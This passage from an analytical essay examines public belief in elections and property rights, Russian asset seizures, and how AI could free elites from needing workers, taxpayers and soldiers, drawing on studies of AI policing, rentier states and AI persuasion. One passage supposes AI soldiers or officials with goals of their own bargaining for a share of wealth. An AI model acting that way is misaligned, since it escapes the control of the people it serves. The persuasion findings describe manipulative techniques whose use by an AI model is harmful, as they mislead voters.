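More than four-fifths of Russians wanted some change, but about 45 per cent wanted the companies to stay private, either with new owners or after the existing owners had paid more. Denisova and colleagues read these answers as a complaint about fairness. Support for markets in general was also weak. In 2015, 27 per cent of Russians preferred an economy based on private property and markets, down from 41 per cent in 1992, while 55 per cent preferred state planning. These figures come from a poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russians Increasingly Believe State Planning Better Than Market Economy* (2015).

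The new owners still grew very rich. Vladimir Potanin, the banker who proposed the 1995 scheme, remained the largest shareholder in the mining company Norilsk Nickel thirty years later. If control through property depended on public belief, he should have lost the company in the 1990s.

Other owners did lose their property, but to the state. In 2003 the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of Yukos, who had been giving money to opposition parties. The following year the state oil firm Rosneft took over the company's largest oil-producing business. Other owners learned from his case that they could keep their property only if they stayed loyal.

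The seizures have become much larger since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By June 2026 the state had taken businesses worth about 6.5 trillion rubles, or $90 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). In the biggest case, it took 550 billion rubles' worth of assets linked to Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the farming company Rusagro, who had been in jail awaiting trial since March 2025. In the first half of 2026, nationalisations made up 42.2 per cent of the value of all mergers and acquisitions in Russia, according to Lenta.ru's *Суммарная стоимость сделок по национализации в России резко выросла* (2026).

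Public opinion alone cannot explain these seizures. Slovaks gave almost the same answers as Russians in 2006, and Bulgarians were even less willing to leave owners alone, but nothing similar has happened in either country. In Russia, unlike in those countries, courts and voters cannot restrain the government. The owners' low legitimacy probably made the seizures easier, since few people would protest to defend a billionaire's oilfield. Denisova and colleagues had already observed that political elites in Russia and Ukraine used public anger about privatisation to move assets to themselves or their supporters. The new owners gained no more legitimacy than the old ones, so someone could take the assets from them too.

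Under a law Vladimir Putin signed in June 2026, the state has three years from discovering a violation to challenge a privatisation, and at most ten years from the date the property left public ownership, as Vesti.ru's *Новый предел по приватизациям* explains. But the limit does not apply to anti-corruption or anti-extremism suits, according to APN's *Истребование незаконно приватизированного имущества ограничено 10 годами* (2026). A law firm's analysis in Kommersant's *Активы пошли другим путем* (2026) found that prosecutors had already been shifting to anti-corruption cases and challenging fewer privatisations. The law therefore offers owners less security than it appears to, because it does not limit the kind of suit prosecutors were increasingly using.

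The state may nonetheless be slowing its seizures. According to the same analysis, they fell to 980 billion rubles in the first eight months of 2026, from 2 trillion a year earlier. In July the prosecutor general dismissed the official who had led the campaign, as The Moscow Times' *Prosecutor General Ousts Official Overseeing Wartime Corporate Asset Seizures* (2026) reported. Owners cannot tell whether the change will last, because the people who slowed the seizures can speed them up again.

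### What disbelief costs an elite

The word "only" in the second premise is too strong. Lukashenko held an election in 2025 although a large part of the country had rejected the previous one, and Russian owners grew rich from companies that most people thought they should give up or at least pay more for. A weaker version that fits these cases is that elites have to pay more to control society through an institution when the public stops believing in it, and they lose control if they cannot pay or the people they are paying refuse to help.

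The harm to elites takes different forms. Lukashenko needed more police and gave up much of his freedom to deal with the West. When the public distrusts property rights, owners are less secure in what they own. Suppose a factory owner can earn 10 per cent a year abroad and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the state will confiscate whatever he invests at home. A new machine then has to return nearly 16 per cent a year before it is worth buying. He invests less, his workers produce less, and he may spend money on winning officials' goodwill that he would otherwise have spent on the factory.

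A discredited election is also less useful to a ruler, because it no longer persuades doubters that he is popular and can start a revolt, as it did in Serbia. But he can still use it to see which governors can deliver the result he ordered, and to make ambitious people compete for his approval. So he may keep holding elections long after he has stopped expecting anyone to believe the count.

These cases are less informative about established democracies. Milošević, Lukashenko and Maduro already controlled much of the police, the courts and the broadcasters when the public turned against them. Politicians and rich donors in a working democracy usually don't, so they might find it harder to make up for lost belief. They might also face a milder kind of disbelief. A voter who thinks money decides elections even when votes are counted honestly has no stolen result to overturn and no deadline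 to act by, so Tucker's reasons for protesting apply much less to her.

When elites do turn to force, how hard it is to use depends on how many people they need to carry it out and how reliable those people are. Milošević could not get enough of his police to fight for him, whatever he offered, but Lukashenko could. If AI made force easier to supply or the forces rulers command more obedient, rulers could stay in power with less public belief in elections or property rights than they need now.

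## AI and the elites' need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers

Milošević lost power when too few of his police would fight for him and he had nothing to replace them with. Elites also depend on other people for production, tax revenue and administration, and their cooperation is harder to get once an elite loses public belief. If AI did the work, an elite could lose that belief and still have the production, revenue, administration and policing it needs.

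Two works from 2025 make this argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* holds that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. Voting and shopping give people some control, but the need for their work may give them more, which is easy to overlook because every modern state has had that need. In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that powerful organisations have an incentive to look after people who bring in money or could remove them from power. Technology companies, for example, have done their programmers' laundry because good programmers were hard to find.

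The two works differ on who would end up in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* is partly about AI systems making so many decisions that no group of people controls the outcome. Drago and Laine expect a few people to control the AI, at least for a while. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay, treats the idea mainly as a useful way to look at the familiar dangers of AI pursuing the wrong goals and power being concentrated in a few hands. The argument about elites has to assume that the AI obeys them, because otherwise they would not gain from needing fewer people.

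### Workers

According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, labour's share of American output has been about 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. People therefore do most of the producing and buying. When earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, workers moved to other tasks. AI could take over those tasks too, and people without wages would also lose most of their power as customers.

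AI may already be reducing employment among some young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment of more experienced workers in those jobs held steady. This is a serious problem for one age group, but the economy is still far from being able to do without workers.

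Even if AI were better than people at everything, people might still have well-paid jobs. Suppose an hour of AI time is worth 100 in drug research, and AI can do a nurse's work twice as fast as a person. An hour of human nursing then frees half an hour of AI time for research, so it is worth up to 50. Goldstein and Salib point out that such wages rise as AI labour becomes more valuable. But these wages also depend on AI being scarce. If AI were so abundant that another hour of it was worth only 2, an hour of human nursing would be worth at most 1, which might not be enough to buy the nurse's food.

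Wages could therefore rise for years before they fell. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified projection in which wages grow at first, then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Good wages early in the transition would not show that workers would keep their bargaining power.

If owners no longer needed workers, workers could no longer threaten them with a strike. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that European elites shared wealth and power partly because unrest would have stopped their factories. He adds that leading AI companies could come to make a similar threat. If most firms in a country relied on a few foreign AI systems, the companies that ran them could shut down much of its economy by withdrawing service. This threat would be weaker if cheap AI that anyone could run were nearly as good. Carvalho took that possibility more seriously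 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a low-cost model in January 2025.

### Taxpayers

A state that relies on income tax has a reason to educate people and keep them healthy. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that parents might still want human teachers, but a government would have less reason to pay for schools if it no longer expected pupils to become taxpayers. If AI companies earned most of the country's income, they would also pay most of the tax. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether that share rises towards the share that resource-rich states get from oil or minerals, which is about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

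Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour:

Maximum labour tax revenue as a share of GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and labour gets 60 per cent of income, the most a government can raise from taxing wages is 0.6/1.3, or 46 per cent of GDP. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum falls to 18 per cent, and if it falls to 5 per cent, the maximum is slightly under 5 per cent. Most governments raise much less than 46 per cent of GDP from wages, so they could lose some of the base without a crisis, but not most of it.

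Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall just as more people need welfare payments. The government would then need AI companies to agree to be taxed instead, and the companies could demand a say in how it spent the money. Relying on fewer taxpayers might therefore make the state more dependent on each of them.

AI could also make it cheaper to collect taxes from people who feel no duty to pay. The million taxpayers described earlier saved the government 160,000 audits a year because they felt that duty. If an audit costs 500, that saves the government 80 million a year. If AI can do the same audit for 5, the saving falls to 800,000, and the government would lose little if taxpayers stopped feeling a duty to pay.

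### Soldiers, police and officials

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two ways soldiers and police limit a government. They come from the population, so they may be unwilling to defend a government that treats it too badly. Individuals can also refuse particular orders, as commanders did in Kyiv in 2004. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits because the government would need fewer people to cooperate.

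If a ruler needs 5,000 officers who will fire on a crowd, and only one officer in five would do it, he has to employ 25,000. If AI does nine-tenths of the work, he needs only 500 willing officers, and can look for them among his most loyal supporters. Like Hume's emperor, he still has to lead his guard by its opinion, but public opinion now matters to him only if it influences those 500.

The Intelligence Curse compares this with the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron let states arm many more ordinary men, and the essay links this to wider sharing of power and lower inequality. The comparison is helpful but too simple, because the Assyrian and Roman empires also used iron weapons, and their foot soldiers did not usually decide how they were governed. A ruler who needs a mass army has to keep it willing to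 fight, but pay, plunder or discipline may be enough.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied an earlier form of AI policing in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They compared more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchasing records. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology and more cameras to go with it. The researchers used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest, because people are more likely to protest in good weather. The same good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

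The weather comparison makes it harder to argue that these places were just becoming calmer. But they may also have improved their policing in other ways when they bought the technology, and China had plenty of human police to act on what the cameras saw. The result is therefore good evidence that AI helps a strong police force discourage protest, but much weaker evidence that AI can replace that force. Even so, discouraging a few people can prevent a large protest. In Granovetter's square, 99 people stayed out because the one person who would have followed the first protester was missing.

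Officials can also obstruct a government by delaying orders they dislike, interpreting rules generously or telling journalists what is happening. *Gradual Disempowerment* notes that AI officials, if the government controlled them successfully, would not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens might welcome much of this, since human officials can use their discretion to favour their friends as well as to resist tyrants. The danger is that AI officials would carry out bad orders as readily as good ones.

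AI could also help to write and interpret laws, and might make them too complicated for people to follow without its help. This would be a problem for rulers too, because a president who could not understand how the tax system reached its decisions would have to trust engineers who claimed to understand it.

### Elections when revolt is hopeless

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation of why elites extended the vote depends on the danger of revolt. In the numerical example, a revolt was worth 60 to the poor, while transfers that the elite paid only under threat were worth 28, so the elite had to offer the vote. Suppose AI reduces the chance that a revolt succeeds, and a failed revolt leaves the poor with nothing. Each unit of transfers that they expect at every threat is worth 2.8 to them, which gives the elite these options:

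| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Value of a revolt | Least the elite must offer to prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | The vote |
| 45% | 27 | About 9.6 whenever there is a threat |
| 20% | 12 | About 4.3 whenever there is a threat |
| 0% | 0 | Nothing |

In this example, the elite no longer needs to offer the vote once a revolt's chance of success drops below about 47 per cent, so AI could remove that need without making a successful revolt impossible or even very unlikely. If the chance fell to zero, the poor could be certain that the elite was cheating them and still have no way to punish it.

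These figures apply to a country where the poor do not yet have the vote. In the original model the elite can never take the vote back, so existing voters would keep setting taxes even if they could no longer revolt. Real elites have taken it back, as France's did in 1850, but they needed enough soldiers or officials to cooperate. AI would therefore threaten an established democracy only if it made resistance hopeless and also made it easier to seize power.

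The model also assumes that the elite cares only about its own income. If AI made the elite extremely rich, it might pay for everyone else to live comfortably even if it had only slight sympathy for them. Drago and Laine call this benevolent charity and regard it as the best that people without economic power could hope for. Those people would have no way to insist on it if the elite's heirs were less generous.

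### Elections when influence is cheap

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of captured democracy, φ is the amount of power that one unit of the elite's money buys. AI could raise it by doing the work of lobbyists, campaign staff and security guards, or by making persuasion cheaper, as in *Polarization by Design*. With 10 landowners and a vote worth 4 units of power to the citizens, doubling φ from 2 to 4 halves what each landowner has to spend to offset democracy:

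Before: 4 / (2 × 10) = 0.2

After: 4 / (4 × 10) = 0.1

The elite also wins more often. Each landowner stops spending when φ × f × G equals 1, where f is how much a little extra power improves the odds of winning and G is the gain from winning. If φ doubles and G stays the same, landowners keep spending until f halves. If that takes 3 more units of power, the elite's power in a democracy rises from 14 to 17, while its total spending falls from 7 to 4.25.

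This calculation assumes that AI helps only the elite. If AI also doubled the power that citizens get from democracy, from 4 to 8, each landowner would have to spend 8/(4 × 10) = 0.2 more than in a nondemocracy, the same as before. Citizens could use AI to find others with the same complaint, read a 900-page bill or run a campaign without rich donors. Nobody has measured φ, so the doubling only illustrates how the model works.

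Labour-replacing AI would also change what the two sides are fighting over. The landowners in the model want control of the state so that they can keep wages low. An owner who needs no workers has no reason to do this. That can help workers, as it did when cotton-picking machines weakened the planters' system of control in the American South. But black Southerners could look for work elsewhere, and workers displaced by AI might not have that option, because AI might compete for jobs in every city at once. The elite would also have a new source of income to defend, because a majority that could not earn wages would want to tax the income from AI.

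An elite that can buy influence cheaply gains less by abolishing elections. Democracy costs each landowner an extra 0.1 instead of 0.2, so ending it would save only half as much. This counts against the premise that elites drop institutions that no longer serve them. AI could remove an elite's reasons to create a democracy and still leave it little reason to end an existing one.

### What oil states can and cannot show

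Some governments already need little from their citizens' work or taxes. These rentier states get their income mainly from abroad, such as from oil sales. Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* use them as a preview of a government funded by AI.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested whether oil-rich states are less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. Ross scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's score five years earlier. In states where fuel exports were worth about 45 per cent of GDP, as in Kuwait in 1995, oil lowered the predicted score by 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect. This fits the argument about labour, since farming needs many workers and its income usually goes to private producers, while an oilfield needs few workers and its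 income often goes to the state.

Ross also looked for reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the effect of oil by 17 per cent. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Low taxes and well-funded armies may therefore explain part of the effect, but on these estimates most of it remains unexplained.

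The finding has a serious weakness. When Ross compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil-rich countries may share something else, such as a history of weak government, that makes them less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by following changes within countries, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

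Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that the effect appears only from about 1980. Before 1940 hardly any country produced much oil, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. This is a good answer to Haber and Menaldo, because oil could not free governments from depending on their citizens while foreign companies took most of the money. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and rights.

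Oil money has probably helped some dictators stay in power since 1980, but this evidence is much less informative about whether a new source of income would destroy an established democracy. In Ross's model, a $10 billion-a-year oil discovery in a country of 20 million people would lower the country's score by 0.93 points if income per head were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

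Norway is the most encouraging example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and its government is still highly democratic. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom The Intelligence Curse quotes, stresses that the country had been a stable democracy with honest officials and a critical press for decades before it found oil. This is good news for today's democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before AI income arrived. But the Norwegian state still needs its people, since about 70 per cent of its revenue comes from sources other than oil and Norwegians staff its army and ministries. Its success in managing a windfall therefore doesn't show that a democracy can survive when the state no longer needs its people.

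Autocracies with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and the same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, argue that rulers such as Oman's built welfare states because they faced credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can return to repression once the threat has passed, and that AI surveillance could prevent such a threat from forming. If they are right, an autocracy with AI is more likely to resemble Equatorial Guinea than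 Oman.

AI could make the problem worse than oil does, because oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to train people for other work, and it takes people to pump, ship and guard it. But AI income may not reach the government as easily as oil income does. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that, as Britain might, uses AI owned mostly by foreign companies. Such a country is almost the reverse of a rentier state, because income its taxpayers used to earn as wages now goes abroad.

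The government could try to tax that income, but AI companies can record their profits in tax havens. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose a surcharge on final purchases of AI services, which each country would collect where people use the AI. The American arms entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that a tax on AI use would mostly make foreign models more attractive, and would require a system for monitoring how people use AI. His first objection is weaker if the tax also covers foreign models. The second is harder to answer, because a government with little need for its citizens could use the monitoring records for other purposes.

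### Goldstein and Salib's reply

Goldstein and Salib think these arguments underestimate democracy. If AI took most jobs, most voters would demand redistribution because they would need it to live. Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to respond with taxes and transfers, as they have before. People would then still have money to spend, so companies would keep producing what people wanted even if AI did nearly all the work.

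*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this reply. Transfers would prevent starvation, but people would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on theirs. Goldstein and Salib respond that a state living on taxes from privately owned AI is not a rentier state. They cite the economist Hazem Beblawi, who helped develop the concept and wrote, "The existence of an internal rent, even substantial, is not sufficient." By his definition, the money must come mainly from abroad, and only a few people can be involved in producing it. A Gulf monarchy that owns its oil can raise money by selling it, without taxing anyone, but citizens who own the AI can refuse to pay taxes or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike.

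This distinction is sound, and the history of oil gives it some support, since oil seems to have held back democracy only after governments took control of the profits. How much the distinction protects the public depends on who owns the AI. Goldstein and Salib consider possibilities ranging from a single government-owned system to cheap models that almost anyone can own, and even AI systems that own themselves. They add that redistribution would itself spread ownership, because people could use some of the money to buy a share.

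Owning shares in AI companies may not give citizens enough bargaining power with the government. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have a claim on its profits but cannot outvote its founders. If every citizen held such shares, the government would still deal with a few executives over taxes, and only those executives could threaten to stop production. South Korean farmers who received land in 1949 could work it themselves, but a citizen with shares in a data centre depends on its managers to pay a dividend and on courts to enforce the claim.

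Goldstein and Salib think that democracy could cope even if one private company owned all the AI. Leaders need majority support to stay in office, and the company's owners would have very few votes. The majority would find it politically easy to tax the company heavily or seize it and share out the proceeds, even if this slowed growth somewhat. They think this arrangement would be stable as long as a small minority of voters produces most of the wealth. As evidence, they note that liberal societies have kept high marginal tax rates on their top earners.

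High tax rates are weak evidence for a case this extreme. Today's rich can move their money or lobby for exemptions, but no single group of them can switch off most of the economy. A government that took over the company's buildings might still need its engineers to keep the AI running. It would then have to bargain with them, and the majority might get much less than it had voted for.

Goldstein and Salib accept that an elite facing no risk of revolution would have no special incentive to share its wealth, but they doubt that AI would remove the risk. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that technology may make very destructive weapons cheap enough for ordinary people to obtain. Leaders might then have more to fear from citizens than they do now. AI soldiers and officials might also have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth in return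 for their obedience, in which case Hume's point about the guard would apply to them too.

A stronger threat of revolt would do more to protect people's incomes than their right to vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor need the vote only if they rarely have a chance to revolt. If they have frequent chances, the elite can keep power by making payments when threatened. Citizens with cheap weapons might therefore get generous transfers from an autocrat. Weapons that could kill millions would also give any government, elected or not, a strong argument for watching everyone closely. The public can rely even less on AI soldiers bargaining for themselves, because the soldiers might accept a deal that left everyone else out.

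Most of the reply assumes that votes still decide who governs. But someone has to collect the taxes if owners refuse to pay for the redistribution that voters demand, and if a majority votes to seize a company, the police have to carry out the seizure, perhaps using AI that the company supplies. If AI let a leader ignore an election with the help of 500 people, those 500 would be her winning coalition, and under the selectorate theory that Goldstein and Salib rely on, she would be expected to spend the money on them.

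Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger for the period before that becomes possible. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary to prevent the outcome Drago and Laine fear, and today's democracies already have elections and a state that needs its people. Voters could use that period to spread control of AI as well as its income, and to limit how much of the police and the army one person can automate. They would have to do so while a general strike or a reluctant police force could still stop a government that refused to accept an election result.

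## AI and public confidence in elections and markets

Voters who have given up on elections are unlikely to use them to limit anyone's control of AI, and AI might help to make voters give up. It could take their jobs, make it hard to tell which recordings are real, argue them out of their opinions, or come to seem more trustworthy than their representatives. There is some evidence for each of these effects, but most of it concerns people's views of policies, candidates or the current state of democracy. Evidence that AI has turned people against elections or markets as institutions is much harder to find.

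### Democracy and capitalism in the polls

A voter who thinks her government is failing may still think elections are the right way to replace it. She must have a good deal of confidence in elections if she is counting on the next one to remove the prime minister. Fear of AI is also a separate matter, since she could dread what AI will do to her job and still expect parliament to protect her.

Pollsters most often ask whether people are satisfied with the way democracy is working in their country. In spring 2026, a median of 45 per cent of adults in 16 high-income countries were satisfied and 54 per cent were dissatisfied, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (2026). The table gives the satisfied share in each country surveyed.

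| Country | Satisfied (%) | Country | Satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 76 | Japan | 44 |
| South Korea | 61 | Hungary | 39 |
| Germany | 60 | Italy | 37 |
| Canada | 56 | Israel | 35 |
| Netherlands | 55 | Spain | 32 |
| Australia | 51 | France | 30 |
| Poland | 49 | United States | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 47 | Greece | 23 |

How satisfied people say they are with democracy depends heavily on who is in government and what has just happened. Pew Research Center's *Satisfaction with functioning of democracy is up in South Korea and Japan* shows that satisfaction in South Korea rose from 28 per cent in 2025 to 61 per cent in 2026. The 2025 survey came soon after a president had tried to impose martial law, and by 2026 the country had elected a new one. South Koreans are unlikely to have changed their minds so quickly about whether elections are a good idea. Over the same year, satisfaction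 rose from 24 to 44 per cent in Japan and fell from 61 to 51 per cent in Australia and from 37 to 30 per cent in the United States. Under a Republican president, 86 per cent of Democrats were dissatisfied, compared with 51 per cent of Republicans.

A median can also exaggerate a change. Across the 12 rich countries that Pew Research Center has surveyed regularly since 2017, the median share of people who were dissatisfied fell from 64 per cent in 2025 to about 54 per cent in the 2026 figures. Nearly all of this apparent recovery comes from South Korea and Japan, and opinion in most of the other countries did not change significantly.

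Support for democracy as a system has been much higher than satisfaction with it. *Democracy's appeal is slipping* (Riccardi, Associated Press) describes an earlier Pew survey of 24 countries in which a median of 77 per cent called representative democracy a good system, but 59 per cent were dissatisfied with how their own was working. That survey predates most people's experience of AI, so it cannot show whether support has fallen since. Americans in 2026 mostly sounded disappointed rather than hostile. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68 per cent thought their democracy used to be a good example for other countries but had not been one recently, while only 7 per cent said it had never been one.

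Some survey results suggest a deeper loss of confidence. Majorities in 20 of 25 countries wanted major changes to their political system or complete reform, but many of the people who wanted change doubted it could happen, according to Pew Research Center's *People Around the World Want Political Change* (2025). Someone who thinks voting cannot change anything no longer believes that votes decide who governs and how, even if she would never call democracy a bad system.

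Americans' views of markets are similarly mixed. Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* reports that 54 per cent viewed capitalism positively in August 2025, down from 60 per cent in 2021 and the lowest share since Gallup first asked in 2010. But 81 per cent viewed free enterprise positively, and views of socialism had barely changed, at 39 per cent positive. Opinion of big business had fallen the most, from 58 per cent positive in 2012 to 37 per cent. Many Americans evidently dislike large companies but don't want to replace the market.

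AI could make public confidence in markets harder to sustain. IGC (2026), a Florida State University report on American attitudes, found that people's views of capitalism are closely related to whether they think one person's gains come at others' expense. An AI boom that enriched a few companies while many people lost work would look very much like some people gaining at others' expense.

People already distrust the AI industry. Of the 198 categories of business that the polling company Morning Consult tracks, AI ranks tenth for distrust after adjusting for how well people know each one, and trust has fallen even as use has grown (Laughlin, *AI Trust Report 2026*, 2026). This need not damage confidence in government. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries including Brazil, China, India and the United States, people strongly supported regulating AI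 and tended to prefer that public bodies do it rather than the companies themselves. Fear of AI seems to make people favour the state on this question, though they may have little faith in either the state or the companies.

### Lost jobs and unfair markets

People more readily accept that others are rich when they think hard work is rewarded. Suppose an accountant trains for six years and then loses her job to software that costs 200 a month, while her firm's profits rise. She made the effort that the market was supposed to reward, so she has good reason to doubt that it does. If the government does nothing to help her, she may come to doubt democracy too.

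The best evidence concerns democracy more than markets. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy, even after allowing for political views, social background and attitudes to technology. In experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States, some participants read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others about one in which it creates jobs. The first group expressed less trust in democracy and was less willing to engage politically on AI.

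The survey took place in April and May 2021, according to an account on Lifeboat, a website about future technology. ChatGPT was released a year and a half later, so hardly anyone surveyed can have lost a job to a chatbot. In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Fuchs and his colleagues warn that fear alone can reduce trust, since AI's effect on jobs has so far been limited. That is a reasonable conclusion from the experiments, but they compared two stories with each other, so the hopeful story may have raised trust as much as the gloomy one lowered it. Answers given minutes after reading a story are also poor evidence of what people will think a year later.

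Many people expect AI to benefit companies at everyone else's expense. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they thought AI would affect the economy. The largest group, 37.5 per cent, expected it to replace workers, lower wages, raise prices, make products worse and benefit only companies. Another 33.5 per cent thought it would mostly make workers better at their jobs. The pessimists were more likely than the optimists to favour taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration. They were also more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020 or, in Canada, for the left-wing New Democrats in 2021.

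These pessimists distrust what the market will do, but they respond by asking elected governments for protection. That could make markets less free without making elections less credible. Elections would be in more danger if voters repeatedly asked for protection and never got it.

Workers whose jobs AI is most likely to affect have not behaved as the mechanism predicts. In Western Europe, according to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, they are less likely than others to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. One possible reason is that many have well-paid office jobs and expect AI to make them more productive. If so, they could change their minds when their employers start replacing them. The threat to other people's jobs may also matter. In *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries,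 some groups who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry wanted more redistribution.

Nobody can yet test the mechanism properly, because it requires larger job losses than AI has caused so far. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that current models give widely different predictions of which occupations are vulnerable, and suggests that this may be why public opinion about AI's effects remains unsettled.

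### Fakes and doubt about what is real

Shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fabricated recording circulated in which a liberal party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The political scientist David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, writes that it may have swayed a very close contest. This is possible but not very likely, because the winning party, Smer, finished about five points ahead of the liberals. To change which party came first, the recording would have had to shift many votes in a couple of days. Altman also sees similar dynamics in the 2016 Brexit referendum, years before AI could write convincing posts. If politics without generative AI can produce the same distrust, blaming AI requires stronger evidence than a list of troubled elections.

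Fakes might do more harm by making people doubt everything. Sarah Kreps and Doug Kriner argue in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) that a voter surrounded by fabricated material could reasonably protect herself by believing nothing. She would then struggle to know what her representatives had done, and might simply vote for her usual party. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found some experimental support for the first part of this argument in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The fake was more likely to leave people unsure than to deceive them, and those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. But it is sensible to distrust social media after seeing a fake, and doing so does not imply distrust of elections.

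Fakes have also been less common than many people feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 viral pieces of AI-generated content across the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and found no clear evidence that this content had changed a result.

A general belief that anything could be fake might help rulers more than it hurts them. In Belarus and Venezuela, voters' photographs of ballots and printed tallies from voting machines gave the public evidence against the official results. If anyone could quickly forge tally sheets in large numbers, a government could claim the genuine ones were forgeries. People need to know that others have seen proof of fraud before they protest together, and this would become harder to know. Witnesses from several parties or digital signatures on each tally would make the government's claim less convincing.

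AI could also produce fake people. Altman imagines a European referendum in 2029 in which AI-generated mothers, retired soldiers and factory workers argue for mass deportations in thousands of online forums. The measure wins 58 per cent of an honestly counted vote. In the example based on Kuran's model, people denounced sham elections once they expected more than 35 per cent of others to do so. Fake citizens could push that expectation above 35 per cent, or an elite could use them to keep it lower, without changing anyone's private opinion of the elections. No one has measured such an effect on confidence in an election.

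### How far AI can persuade voters

The largest experiment on AI persuasion is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three studies, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people whom no model had tried to persuade. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Among the participants followed up a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

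*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that combining the most effective persuasion techniques moved opinion by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. The same techniques made the models' claims less accurate.

Whether this gives elites an advantage depends on who can build a persuasive model. Ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points, and giving a model personal information about the participant added less than 1. Special training helped more, raising the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a far larger commercial model. Persuasive AI may therefore be available to small parties and protest groups, though they would still have to get people to talk to it.

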